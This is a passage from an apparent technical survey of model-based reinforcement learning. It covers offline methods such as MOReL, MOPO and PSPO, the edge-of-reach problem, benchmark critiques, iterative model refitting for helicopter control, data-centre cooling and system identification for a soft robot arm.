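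MOReL's guarantee compares the trained policy with the best possible one. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, HALT gives −1 per step, training finds the best policy in the model, and the distribution of starting states is known. Then

loss ≤ 4γα/(1−γ)² + 2/(1−γ) · E[γ^T],

where α is the largest total variation error of any pair not treated as unknown, and T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown pair in the real system. With γ = 0.99, the largest conceivable loss is 200. The second term is 181 if the best policy enters unknown territory after 10 steps, and 1.3 if it does so after 500. A longer log reduces the first term, but it does not help with the second if the logging policy never goes where the best policy needs to go.

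No other method can avoid this problem. Suppose 0.2% of the best policy's discounted visits are to pairs missing from an unlimited log. MOReL then loses at most 40, and Kidambi and colleagues construct a system in which every method loses at least 1.1. Both bounds grow in the same way with the effective horizon and the share of missing visits, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a model without HALT, using logs from partly trained policies. For the hopper, half cheetah and walker, real performance could deteriorate after a few hundred updates, as one would expect from model exploitation. With HALT, real performance rose almost steadily, and the policy's value in the model never greatly exceeded its real value.

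### Scores on the random logs, then and now

The table gives normalised scores for policies trained on random logs. MOPO extends MBPO, which has no penalty. The last four rows come from *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PSPO and compares it with other methods, including EPQ, which uses no model, and ADM, which uses one.

| Method | Half cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
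|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 30.7 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| MOPO | 35.4 | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| MOReL, 2020 figures | 25.6 | 53.6 | 37.3 |
| MOReL, 2026 figures | 38.9 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| EPQ | 33.0 | 32.1 | 23.0 |
| ADM | 45.4 | 32.7 | 22.2 |
| PSPO | 37.7 | 31.9 | 22.1 |

In the 2026 comparison, ADM has the best score for the half cheetah, MOReL for the hopper and EPQ for the walker. Lin and colleagues took some results from the original papers and reproduced others. The two sets of figures for MOReL differ so much that small differences between papers are weak evidence that one method is better. If MOReL's 2020 figures are right, none of the newer methods in the table matches it on the hopper or the walker.

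Many of the recent scores are near 32 for the hopper and 22 for the walker. Both robots earn 1 for every step they stay upright, plus a reward for forward speed. A robot that stood still for all 1,000 steps would have a return of about 1,000, which is a score of 31 for the hopper and 22 for the walker. Training on the random logs may have taught the robots to stay upright but not to run. MOReL's result for a four-legged robot called Ant fits this explanation. Ant also earns 1 per step for staying up, and after training on a random log it had an average return of 1,001, with a standard deviation of 3 between training runs.

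The half cheetah's episodes do not end when it tips over, so its random log contains long stretches of movement that a policy can build on.

The effect of the logging policy is clearest in the average scores over the three robots:

| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO (2020) | 20 | 29 | 53 | 44 |
| MOReL (2020 figures) | 39 | 72 | 61 | 86 |
| ADM | 33 | 91 | 89 | 110 |
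| PSPO (2026) | 31 | 97 | 95 | 113 |

PSPO scores 68 points more than MOPO on the medium logs, but only about 10 more on the random logs. The medium-replay logs are five to ten times smaller than the random logs, yet give far better results. They contain all the behaviour from the first clumsy attempts to a moderately good gait, much like the log of a learning agent in CyGIL.

Kidambi and colleagues made a similar comparison with logs of equal size. MOReL's half cheetah had a return of 2,698 when trained on a random log and 6,028 when trained on a log from a partly trained policy. For the hopper, the returns were 2,354 and 3,642. The partly trained hopper policy itself had a return of only about 1,000, so MOReL learned a better policy than that even from the random log.

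### Sampling models instead of penalising them

PSPO trains ten networks on the log and draws one for each simulated transition, without penalising uncertainty. It draws a network more often if it fits the current value estimates better. To measure the fit, PSPO takes a batch of state-action pairs and compares each pair's estimated value Q(s,a) with the reward plus γ times the average next value that the network predicts. The network's weight is proportional to exp(−βF), where F is the average squared difference and β is 1 in the main experiments. PSPO recomputes the weights as the values and the policy change.

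Lin and colleagues call the weights a posterior, the Bayesian term for probabilities updated on evidence. Unusually, the evidence here comes from F, which compares a network with the agent's own value estimates instead of with recorded transitions. A network could therefore gain weight because its errors match an overestimated value. The networks learn from the log first, which limits how far their predictions can depart from it where data are plentiful.

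On the half cheetah's medium log, the weights on PSPO's ten networks were so uneven that it effectively used between one and two of them. On the hopper's medium-expert log, it effectively used about seven.

PSPO also penalises policies that choose actions very differently from the logging policy, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. Removing this penalty lowered scores on the random logs by 13% to 68%, and giving all ten networks equal weight lowered them by 14% to 68%. PSPO is therefore closer to pessimistic methods than its description as "pessimism-free" suggests.

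It had the best score on 13 of 18 D4RL logs, none of them from a random policy. It also outperformed MOPO in a simulated currency market with random price movements, where the logging policy held its position 80% of the time.

One disadvantage of PSPO is that its models consistently overestimated returns. Someone who cannot test a policy can treat its value in MOReL's model as a cautious forecast, but cannot do the same with PSPO's predictions, even when PSPO produces the better policy.

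### When a perfect model makes things worse

If model error were the only problem, these methods should improve as their models do. To test this, Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced MOPO's learned model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged (*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The trained policies failed completely on most of the tasks. Sims and colleagues infer that other methods of this type would fail too, because any penalty based on model error is zero when the model has no errors.

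The short simulated runs cause this. Suppose a log covers positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, and each simulated run starts from a logged position and lasts five steps of at most one position each. A run can then reach position 15 only on its last step. The algorithm uses the estimated value of position 15 to update the value of position 14, but no simulated step starts from position 15, so nothing corrects that estimate. If the value network's initial guess for position 15 is 50 and the true value is 0, position 14 soon appears to have a value of about 49.5 and position 13 about 49. The policy learns to head for position 15, which produces more runs that end there.

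If the values were stored in a table, the error would stop at 50. But a neural network tends to raise the values of neighbouring positions together, so raising the value of position 14 also raises that of position 15, which then raises that of position 14 again. On the walker's medium-expert log, the estimated values grew exponentially. Simulated rewards would have had to be around 100 million to justify those values, but the rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones.

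Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states. In a small test environment, correcting only these states' values made training work. They conclude that earlier penalties helped mainly by accident, by making regions far from the log less attractive. Their method, RAVL, lowers uncertain value estimates directly and still works when the model is perfect.

This is consistent with MOPO's guarantee, which assumes that training finds the best policy in the penalised model. Training on short runs may not find it if the values at the end of those runs go uncorrected. Model error may still be harmful. The Doom controllers trained on complete simulated episodes, without any estimated values, so edge-of-reach states cannot explain their failure. Edge-of-reach states also cause no problem for value iteration on a table, because it updates every state.

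Longer runs are another remedy. The estimated value at the end of an H-step run has weight γ^H in the estimate at the start. For γ = 0.99, this weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, routinely uses runs of 64 to 512 steps and stops a run when the networks disagree too much. It applies no penalty, and versions with short runs failed because they severely overestimated values. However, errors in the predicted states accumulate over long runs, which was the original reason for keeping runs short.

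### Do the benchmarks flatter the methods?

Xiao and colleagues cite the MOPO, MOReL and D4RL papers as examples of optimism about learning from fixed logs. They object that successes depend on near-optimal logs, an objection that applies especially to pessimism. They do not expect pessimism to have a major advantage over the plug-in method in the worst case.

Other researchers have found that some benchmarks use logs from a good policy with added noise, but the trained policy is not compared with the noise-free original. They have also found that a single round of cautious improvement on the logging policy does surprisingly well on common benchmarks, which may mean that the tasks and logs are unusually favourable.

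Fu and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that logs from trained agents can give a misleading sense of progress, and D4RL also includes human demonstrations, hand-written controllers and undirected movement through mazes. The results on the random logs partly answer Xiao and colleagues. These logs contain no near-optimal behaviour, yet ADM reaches 45% of the way from random to expert performance on the half cheetah, so learning to run evidently does not depend on finding one exact sequence of actions, as opening a combination lock does. But the large gains since 2020 are on the other logs, as the objection would predict.

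How researchers choose settings can also inflate scores. For most logs, Yu and colleagues tried runs of one and five steps with penalties of 1 and 5, and reported the combination that performed best in the real task. Someone who has only a log cannot do this. The choice of temperature in the Doom experiment had the same weakness. Fu and colleagues propose tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others, for example tuning on the half cheetah's random log and testing on the hopper's.

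### What the log does not contain

A model can generalise somewhat beyond its log. Yu and colleagues recorded the four-legged Ant while it learned to run straight ahead, then rewarded it for running at an angle. At 30 degrees, MOPO's average return was 2,531, higher than the 2,312 of the best recorded episode. At 45 degrees it fell short of the best recorded episode, with 2,571 against 3,169. At 60 degrees it averaged 841 against 1,954, and at 90 degrees its average return was negative.

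Pessimism makes it harder for an agent to improve on the logged behaviour. In Ni and colleagues' two-action problem, the recorded action succeeds half the time and the other never occurs in the log. With a large enough penalty on unfamiliar actions, the agent always picks the recorded action, however good the other one is. NEUBAY instead trains an agent with memory across many plausible models. The unseen action is better in some models and worse in others, so the agent learns to try it after deployment and keep whichever action works better.

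Suppose such an agent has 100 turns and uses ten of them to test the unseen action, enough to tell which action is better. If the unseen action succeeds 10% of the time, the agent loses 4 successes on average by testing it. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the agent gains 40. Consistent with this, Ni and colleagues find that their approach does best on low-quality logs and on medium-quality logs with moderate coverage. Across 33 benchmark logs, it was about as good as the leading pessimistic methods overall and set new records on seven.

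Experimenting is harder to justify if a failed test damages the robot. An agent that experiments after deployment collects the missing data in the real system, and no one chooses when this happens or how it is supervised. The alternative is to collect new data deliberately and refit the model before relying on the policy, as in the helicopter case below.

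## A simulated helicopter: refitting the model on the new policy's data

Pessimistic methods keep the trained policy close to the log. An alternative is to let the policy leave the log, record what happens in the real system and refit the model, as CyGIL's training loop did with a table of counts. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for such a loop and test the loop on a simulated helicopter. The guarantee holds even when none of the available models matches the real system.

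Suppose the air drag on a helicopter is 0.1·v², where v is its speed, but the model assumes that drag is proportional to speed. In a log of flights at 2 metres per second the drag is 0.4, so the fitted model is 0.2·v. At 10 metres per second this model predicts a drag of 2, while the true drag is 10. An optimiser using the model would therefore underestimate the drag in fast flight, and adding more slow flights to the log would not correct this.

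If half the log came from flights at 10 metres per second, the least-squares fit would be 0.97·v. Its prediction for fast flight would be 9.7, which is nearly right, but its prediction for slow flight would rise from 0.4 to 1.9. New data for one row of a transition table leave the other rows unchanged, but a simpler model uses the same few parameters for every situation, so the mix of situations in the log determines where the model is accurate.

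### What a single fit guarantees

Ross and Bagnell first analyse the usual procedure: draw state-action pairs from an exploration distribution ν, fit a model once and optimise a policy π̂ in it. They use costs instead of rewards, so J(π) is the expected discounted cost of a policy π, and lower is better. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and π̂ is the best policy in the model, then for every policy π

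J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + ½ · (c(π̂) + c(π)) · γ/(1−γ)² · ε.

Here ε is the model's average L1 error on ν, and c(π) is the concentrability ratio, the largest ratio of π's visit frequency to the frequency in ν. For γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 and ratios of 2 for both policies, π̂'s cost exceeds π's by at most 1.8, where the highest possible cost is 10. If π̂ visits some state-action pair 100 times as often as it appears in ν, the bound rises to 46, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible cost. Ross and Bagnell show that in some systems the extra cost equals the bound.

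As with MOReL, no method can avoid depending on how well the data cover the comparison policy, measured here by c(π). The drawback of fitting only once is that the result also depends on c(π̂). Nobody knows π̂ when collecting the log, and optimisation tends to make c(π̂) large by steering π̂ towards rarely sampled regions where the model underestimates the cost.

The safest ν is then often uniform over all state-action pairs, which limits both ratios to the number of pairs. The waterworks pump has 9 pairs, but most other systems have vastly more, and few of them can be sampled uniformly.

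### Refitting in rounds

Ross and Bagnell's remedy extends DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an algorithm for learning to imitate an expert:

1. Start with an initial model and compute the best policy for it.
2. Collect new transitions from the real system. For each one, toss a coin to decide whether to draw it from ν or from a run of the current policy.
3. Add the new transitions to all earlier ones.
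4. Fit the model to the pooled log, compute the best policy for it and return to step 2.

To draw a transition from the current policy, one runs the policy, stops after each step with probability 1−γ, and keeps the last transition. This samples situations in proportion to their discounted visit frequency.

After the last round, one can use the policy that performed best in the real system or pick one at random for each episode. The guarantee covers both choices. The final policy usually does equally well, but Ross and Bagnell can prove this only if the policies' visit frequencies converge over the rounds.

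### Why a wrong model can be good enough

Let ε_n be the average L1 error of round n's model on the data collected in that round. Half of these data come from the model's own policy π_n and half from ν, so ε_n is the average of the errors on the two halves. By the simulation lemma, π_n costs more than π by at most

½ · γ/(1−γ)² · (error along π_n's path + error along π's path).

The error along π's path is at most c(π) times the error on ν. Since c(π) is never below 1, the sum in brackets is at most 2·c(π)·ε_n, and the loss is at most c(π) · γ/(1−γ)² · ε_n. The bound no longer includes the ratio for the trained policy, because the new data measure the model's error where that policy goes.

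It remains to show that ε_n is small on average. Each model meets data that it was not fitted to, from a policy that may exploit its errors. But those data then enter the pool, and the next model has to account for them. A learner is called "no-regret" if its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single model, chosen afterwards with all the data in hand. Refitting to the whole pool has this property for many kinds of model, given a suitable penalty on extreme parameters. The best policy π̂ from all rounds then satisfies

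J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + c(π) · γ/(1−γ)² · (ε_best + regret),

where ε_best is the lowest average error that any single model in the class achieves on the pooled data. The regret typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N rounds. With γ = 0.9, c(π) = 2 and ε_best = 0.01, the loss approaches at most 1.8, wherever the trained policies go.

The exploration distribution still has to cover one good policy. Random play in the combination lock doesn't, so the guarantee is useless there unless the log also includes correct episodes.

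In Ross and Bagnell's summary, either the loop finds good policies or no model in the class fits the pooled data well. Someone who still gets poor policies after many rounds, despite good exploration data and a good optimiser, therefore has reason to try a richer class of models. After a single fit, a bad policy doesn't show that the class is too limited, because a model can fit its log almost perfectly and still produce a bad policy.

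### Hovering and flying a funnel

The simulated helicopter has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In one task it had to hover despite random forces, with either no control delay or a one-step delay. In the other, called a nose-in funnel, it had to fly four circles with its nose pointing at the centre.

For hovering, Ross and Bagnell used a linear model, which cannot represent the effects of the delay. For the funnel, they used a separate linear model for each time step. They compared three exploration distributions: the target path with small random changes to states and actions, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its commands. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

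| Task | Rounds × transitions | One-off fitting | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no delay | 50 × 100 | Good with one of three distributions | Good with all three |
| Hover, delay | 100 × 100 | Good with one of three distributions | Good with all three |
| Funnel | 100 × 500 | Worse than refitting with each distribution | Good with all three |

The paper plots the costs on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000,000 and gives few exact figures. It does report that a method that adjusts the hover controller directly, without a model, still had an average cost of about 15,000 after 100 rounds, even with 500 transitions per round instead of 100.

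Refitting also produced better hover controllers than the expert's, which came from linearising the true equations around the hover state. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that state, where the linearisation was less accurate. The refitted model was also linear, but it was fitted to data from the states the helicopter actually visited.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

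*The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how a model with low average error can still make a mistake that matters. The agent's first action decides whether it reaches a heavily penalized state. One model is wrong only about that first step, and a second model is wrong everywhere except the first step. Maximum likelihood always picks the first model, even though it leads to the worse policy.

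The guarantee does not rule this out. With γ = 0.9, the first step makes up 10% of the discounted visits. A prediction that puts all its probability on the wrong next state has an L1 error of 2, so the average error is 0.2. Multiplying by γ/(1−γ)² gives 18, which is above the highest possible cost of 10.

Vemula and colleagues instead judge a model by whether its predicted next states have the right value for the current policy. In a small version of the example, this led the learner to choose the useful model more often. The method requires evaluating the policy in the model, which is difficult in large problems.

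They also repeated the helicopter experiment with less optimisation, making one pass of improvement along the target path in each new model instead of searching for the best policy. With the same amount of data, this gave better policies and needed far fewer calls to the optimiser. The method depends more on a good exploration distribution, because the distribution now determines where the policy improves as well as where the model is accurate.

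### Starting from a teacher's flight

The simulator came from an earlier paper, Abbeel and Ng's *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Their method starts with a log of a teacher performing the task. It fits a model, optimises a policy and tests it on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the method stops. Otherwise it adds the failed test to the log and repeats the process.

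The teacher's data make the model accurate along the teacher's path, so the model's estimate of the teacher's policy's value is accurate. The new policy is optimal in the model, so its estimated value is at least as high. If it performs clearly worse than the teacher's policy in reality, the model must have overestimated it. By the simulation lemma, the new policy must then have visited poorly modelled situations, so the failed test supplies the data that the model lacked. Such failures can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate enough, and the limit grows polynomially with the number of states.

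Abbeel and Ng note that poor demonstrations are enough if they pass through the parts of the state space that a good policy would use.

The proof assumes that the model class contains the true system. If it doesn't, later data can make the model worse along the teacher's path, as fast flights did for slow flight in the drag example. The model may then predict that flying like the teacher works less well than it does, and nothing steers the optimiser back to that path. In Ross and Bagnell's comparison, this method improved at first and then levelled off. It used the expert only in the first round, so by round 50 the expert's data made up 2% of the log. Their own method keeps that share at about half.

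The theoretical number of demonstrations is also far too large to be practical. For a system the size of the waterworks pump, with ten-step episodes and a tolerance of 1 on a total reward of about 10, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives more than 500 billion.

On a real helicopter, a few minutes of flight data were enough. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) report in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* that they never needed more than three rounds. They needed two for funnels. The first model was good enough for flips and rolls, even though it was fitted to five minutes of upright flight and both manoeuvres turn the helicopter upside down. The model could extrapolate because it described forces relative to the helicopter's body and treated gravity separately, so apart from gravity, a control input has the same effect whichever way up the helicopter is.

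Some early controllers switched rapidly between high and low commands and flew badly on the real helicopter. Abbeel and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for changing the commands rather than by collecting more data.

### The risk in each round

Each round takes a policy tested only in a model known to be imperfect and runs it on the real system. Taken literally, Ross and Bagnell's sampling rule needs a separate flight for each transition from the current policy, or about 2,500 flights over 50 rounds of hovering. Keeping every transition from a flight would reduce this to a few seconds of flight per round, but neighbouring transitions are not independent. During training, Ross and Bagnell ended a flight when the simulated helicopter strayed too far from hovering. With a real helicopter, a pilot would have to take over in time.

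Abbeel and Ng argue that policies trying to do the task well are safer than policies designed to explore. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of flight by moving the control sticks through their full range, and the strain broke the rotor head apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of optimised policies they had flown had jerked the helicopter back and forth like that. This record is encouraging, but it does not show that an optimised policy is safe in situations the model predicts wrongly.

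### Where to spend new data

Even a large log from a successful agent does not remove the need for new data. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with neural-network models on 31 tasks, then trained new agents on the first agents' complete logs. The new agents generally did worse with the same data because their policies drifted into situations that the first agents had seldom visited. In a maze, the first agent's log contained a median of 650 visits to the places along its own final path, but only about 55 to those along a new agent's path.

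In CyGIL, new agents did learn from another agent's log, but that simulator was a table for one small task. Chen, Shi and colleagues found that new interaction equal to 6% of the log could restore performance if the agent collected it when its model predicted badly. They also found that expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance, and they recommend recording exploratory behaviour as well.

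The simplest way to collect new interaction data is to run the current policy. *VLAW* (2026) does this for robot arms, adding successes and failures to the log in every round. Its original model had learned mostly from successful demonstrations and was too optimistic.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) look for the model's errors more deliberately. They train policies that earn unrealistically high rewards by exploiting flaws in the model or in the learned reward, run those policies on the real robot and refit. People wearing virtual-reality headsets also explore the model to find situations it predicts badly. For a humanoid robot learning to lift a box by its handle, seven rounds of targeted collection supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data. The policy could change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians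 per step, which limits how violently the robot can move when a policy exploits these flaws.

Pessimism can make a policy avoid unfamiliar situations. The policy then gathers no data about them, so the model never learns how to recover when a disturbance pushes the system there. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RECON, a method that uses two policies. A cautious policy performs the task, while an explorer seeks uncertain situations from which the model predicts the cautious policy can return to expert-like behaviour. The explorer controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode and is not used after training.

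The table compares RECON with an earlier method that trains the same kind of cautious policy but has no explorer. The figures are success rates in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Without explorer | RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 41% | 100% |
| Closing a tap | 30% | 70% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% | 70% |

An explorer that sought only uncertainty did worse later in training, most clearly in the point maze and a walking task. RECON tests whether a situation is recoverable using the same model that the new data are meant to correct, so the test may be unreliable in situations far from those in the log.

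*PlayWorld* (2026) collects varied play that stays close to the actions the robot's policy would naturally take. It does not use the model's uncertainty to control the real robot, because the model would need frequent updates during collection. The robot's exploratory behaviour would then keep changing with the model, making the robot harder to monitor.

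## Data-centre cooling and a soft robot: when random inputs are enough

The helicopter's model needed new flight data in every round, but for some systems a few hours of random inputs are enough to fit a model that can control the real equipment. Lazic, Lu and colleagues tested this on the server floor of a large data centre, where setting up the cooling controls usually took weeks (*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, 2018).

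The floor had many dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a valve for chilled water. The controller had to keep the air temperature in front of the servers and the pressure difference between aisles close to their targets, using as little fan power and water as possible. It could not control the servers' workload or the temperature of the incoming water.

### Random changes within safe limits

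During exploration, a program changed every fan speed and valve opening at random every 30 seconds. If u is the current setting, the next one was

max(u_min, min(u_max, u + v)),

where v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The limits u_min and u_max came from past operation, and Δ was small because sudden changes can wear out the hardware. Each change starts from the previous setting, so a fan can stay fast or slow long enough for temperatures to respond. If the program drew a completely new setting every 30 seconds, much of the effect on slow-moving temperatures would average out.

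The model predicts the next measurements x from the last five time steps:

x_t = Σ A_k · x_{t−k} + Σ B_k · u_{t−k} + C · d_{t−1},

where the sums run over k = 1 to 5, d contains the workload and water temperature, and A_k, B_k and C are tables of weights. Lazic and colleagues assumed that each measurement depends only on nearby units, and that units in similar positions share the same weights. Predicting the temperature of the air leaving a unit then takes only 21 weights. Three hours contain 360 time steps, so if 50 units shared these weights, the log would supply 18,000 examples.

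The true physics is not linear, but the controller kept to the same fan and valve limits used during exploration, and a linear approximation was good enough within those limits.

### Planning again every 30 seconds

The controller used model-predictive control. At each step, it planned the next few minutes to minimise a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the targets and the squared amounts by which fan and valve settings exceeded their minimums. It carried out only the first step of the plan, then took new measurements and planned again. A plan contained about 1,200 settings, which would be ten steps, or five minutes, with two settings for each of 60 units. As in the random MDPs, a short horizon limits the damage from model errors.

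Replanning corrects many of the remaining errors. Suppose the model misses a heat source that warms an aisle by 0.1 °C per step. If the controller followed a fixed plan for an hour, the aisle could end up 12 °C too warm. If it measures the temperature and adjusts for any error at every step, the aisle stays about 0.1 °C too warm, provided the model predicts the valve's effect correctly.

Measuring the temperature does not show whether a cheaper combination of fan speed and water flow would have produced the same temperature. A controller with a poor model can therefore hold the right temperature at too high a cost.

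### Three logs compared

Lazic and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to each of three logs and let each model control the floor for about a day. The costs below are in the planner's units and include only times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Log used for the model | Share of data close to targets | Average cost | Cost under equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
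| 3 hours of random exploration | 86% | 110 | 110 |
| 1 week of the existing controllers | 77% | 118 | 118 |
| 3 hours of planning without exploration | 88% | 140 | 137 |

The incoming water was warmer during the test of the third model. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, asked how much this affected the comparison. The last column therefore weights each model's costs by the mix of water temperatures and workloads in the first test, which hardly changes the result.

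Random exploration's advantage over the existing controllers' log is less certain. If all the data are included, the average cost is 115.9 for random exploration and 116.6 for the controllers' log, although the model from the controllers' log also missed its targets more often.

Still, three hours of exploration did at least as well as a log 56 times as long. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model can predict that air temperature well without learning what the valve does. For the third log, the program planned with its latest estimates from the start, as in the plug-in method. Its settings varied more than those of the existing controllers, but it made no random changes.

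Lazic and colleagues also compared the model from random exploration with the existing controllers. With the same temperature targets, the model reduced the cost of cooling the floor by 6%. When it directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers, the saving was about 9%. The existing controllers were cheaper when the water was cold and the workload was low. Lazic and colleagues note that measuring the savings precisely would take longer tests.

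Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with logs from two commercial buildings. They trained neural networks to predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow each action. The existing rule-based controller had kept many settings the same throughout its log, and the trained networks' predictions did not depend on the actions. Prediction error on the log did not reveal this, so Luo and colleagues changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction changed as engineers expected.

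Luo and colleagues eventually discarded the old log and trained only on data from their own exploring controller, although they had only about a tenth as much of it. In three-month tests, the controller used 9% and 13% less energy than rule-based control. They also made several other improvements and could not test them separately, so it is unclear how much discarding the old log contributed.

Some controllers trained from fixed logs work in practice. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports energy savings of 14% to 21% over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre. But field tests are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

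### Why a short log can be enough

Each position of the combination lock has its own row in the table, but in a linear system the same few weights apply everywhere. Once we know those weights, we can predict what happens in situations that never occurred in the log.

Suppose x is an aisle's temperature above its target, u is the extra valve opening, and

x_{t+1} = a · x_t + b · u_t + w_t,

where w is random noise, a = 0.9 and b = −0.5. The usual way to estimate a and b is least squares, which picks the values that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2023), in *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification*, give the general solution. If z_t lists everything the prediction uses (here x_t and u_t) and y_t is the value to predict (here x_{t+1}), the estimated weights are

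θ̂ = ( Σ y_t z_tᵀ ) · ( Σ z_t z_tᵀ )⁻¹.

This requires the matrix in the second bracket to have an inverse. In the example, its determinant is Σx² · Σu² − (Σxu)², which must not be zero.

Now suppose a script always sets u = 0.8x. Both terms of the determinant are then 0.64 · (Σx²)², so the determinant is zero. The log contains only the pattern x_{t+1} = 0.5 · x_t + w_t, which fits every pair with a + 0.8b = 0.5:

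| a | b | What the aisle would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.5 | Cool slowly by itself, faster with the valve open (the truth) |
| 0.5 | 0 | Cool quickly by itself, whatever the valve does |
| 1.3 | −1 | Overheat unless the valve opens |

Even with an endless log, we could not tell these pairs apart. An optimiser using the second pair would leave the valve alone to save water and predict that the temperature would behave as before, but the typical deviation from the target would actually double.

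Adding a random change v to the script, so that u = 0.8x + v, solves the problem. The standard error of b is then about σ_w / (σ_v · √n), where σ_w and σ_v are the standard deviations of the noise and the random changes, and n is the number of steps. If both standard deviations are 1, three hours of 30-second steps give a standard error of about 0.05. A log 56 times as long can make up for random changes 7.5 times smaller, but no log is long enough without any random changes.

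Inputs that vary enough to determine all the weights are called persistently exciting. Ziemann and colleagues explain that the error of a well-excited model is typically proportional to

noise · √( (number of weights + ln(1/δ)) / number of samples ),

with probability at least 1−δ. The number of possible situations does not appear in this formula.

### Random exploration is close to the best possible

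A more sophisticated way of exploring would not help much in linear-quadratic control. In these problems, the system is linear, the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the inputs, and the best policy multiplies the state by a fixed table of weights K. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, study a learner that does not know the system and pays for its mistakes while it learns. Their method is simple:

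1. Start with a controller that keeps the system stable.
2. Estimate A and B, the weights on the state and the inputs, by least squares.
3. Compute the best controller for these estimates and add random noise to its inputs.
4. Re-estimate after periods that double in length, with less noise each time.

Over T steps, the total cost exceeds that of the best linear controller by an amount of order √(d_u² · d_x · T), where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of state variables. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic and system-dependent factors. The extra cost per step scales as 1/√T, so it falls to about a tenth when the run is 100 times as long.

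The method tolerates imperfect estimates because, once they are fairly accurate, the loss grows with the square of their error. But it still needs the noise, because if the inputs are always K times the state, then for any matrix Δ, a system with weights A − ΔK and B + Δ produces the same data as the real one. The script with the valve is the simplest example. The data-centre model trained on data from planning without exploration may have had the same problem.

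Random inputs work poorly in some linear systems. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, describe chains in which the input acts directly on only one state and reaches the others through weak links. If each link passes on half the signal, about a thousandth is left after ten links. Estimating a weight there as precisely as at the start takes about a million times as much data, and a million is also roughly the number of episodes random play needs to open the ten-position lock. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that for some such systems, the data any method needs grows exponentially with the number of states. In the data centre, every unit has its own fan and valve, which keeps such chains short.

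Learning to control these systems can be exponentially hard too, according to *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Pappas and colleagues, 2022). This is compatible with Simchowitz and Foster's result, because the system-dependent factors in their bound can be very large.

### A soft arm trained in its own model

Least squares also works for curved relationships, as long as the prediction is a weighted sum of known functions, such as u, u² and u³. *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (2024) shows that independent random inputs can be persistently exciting for many systems of this kind. This is because a weighted sum of functions like these is either zero everywhere or zero only at exceptional points, and random inputs almost never land only on those points.

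In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a polynomial model to train a policy for a real robot. The robot is a 30-centimetre silicone arm that hangs from a mount and bends when air inflates its chambers. Five of its six chambers were usable, and cameras tracked its tip and midpoint.

The log came from a scripted sequence of 400 randomly chosen pressure settings, each held for 20 seconds, which took 2.2 hours in total. After each change, the arm swung and then came to rest. Kaundinya and colleagues fitted one polynomial to the resting positions and others to the swings around them. The resting-position polynomial has 56 weights for each coordinate, so 400 resting positions are plenty. The whole model has 6,924 weights, and fitting it took five minutes.

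Holding the right pressures for a few seconds brings the arm to a resting position. This doesn't require a long sequence of correct actions, so random settings can cover the arm's whole range of movement.

Kaundinya and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO for three hours, entirely in the model, to make the tip follow moving targets. They estimate that the same training on the robot would have taken three years. The policy worked on the real arm without further training. It traced four paths ten times each: a figure of eight, and a square at three speeds. Its average error was 20% lower than that of model-predictive control, which used the same polynomial model but could update its commands only half as often.

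The error was also 40% lower than that of the better of two policies trained in neural-network models, a recurrent network with 4.8 million weights and a transformer with 1.7 million. All the models were trained on the same amount of data, but the networks used data from continuously changing pressures, while the polynomial used data from held pressures. The comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the polynomial and how much from the type of data.

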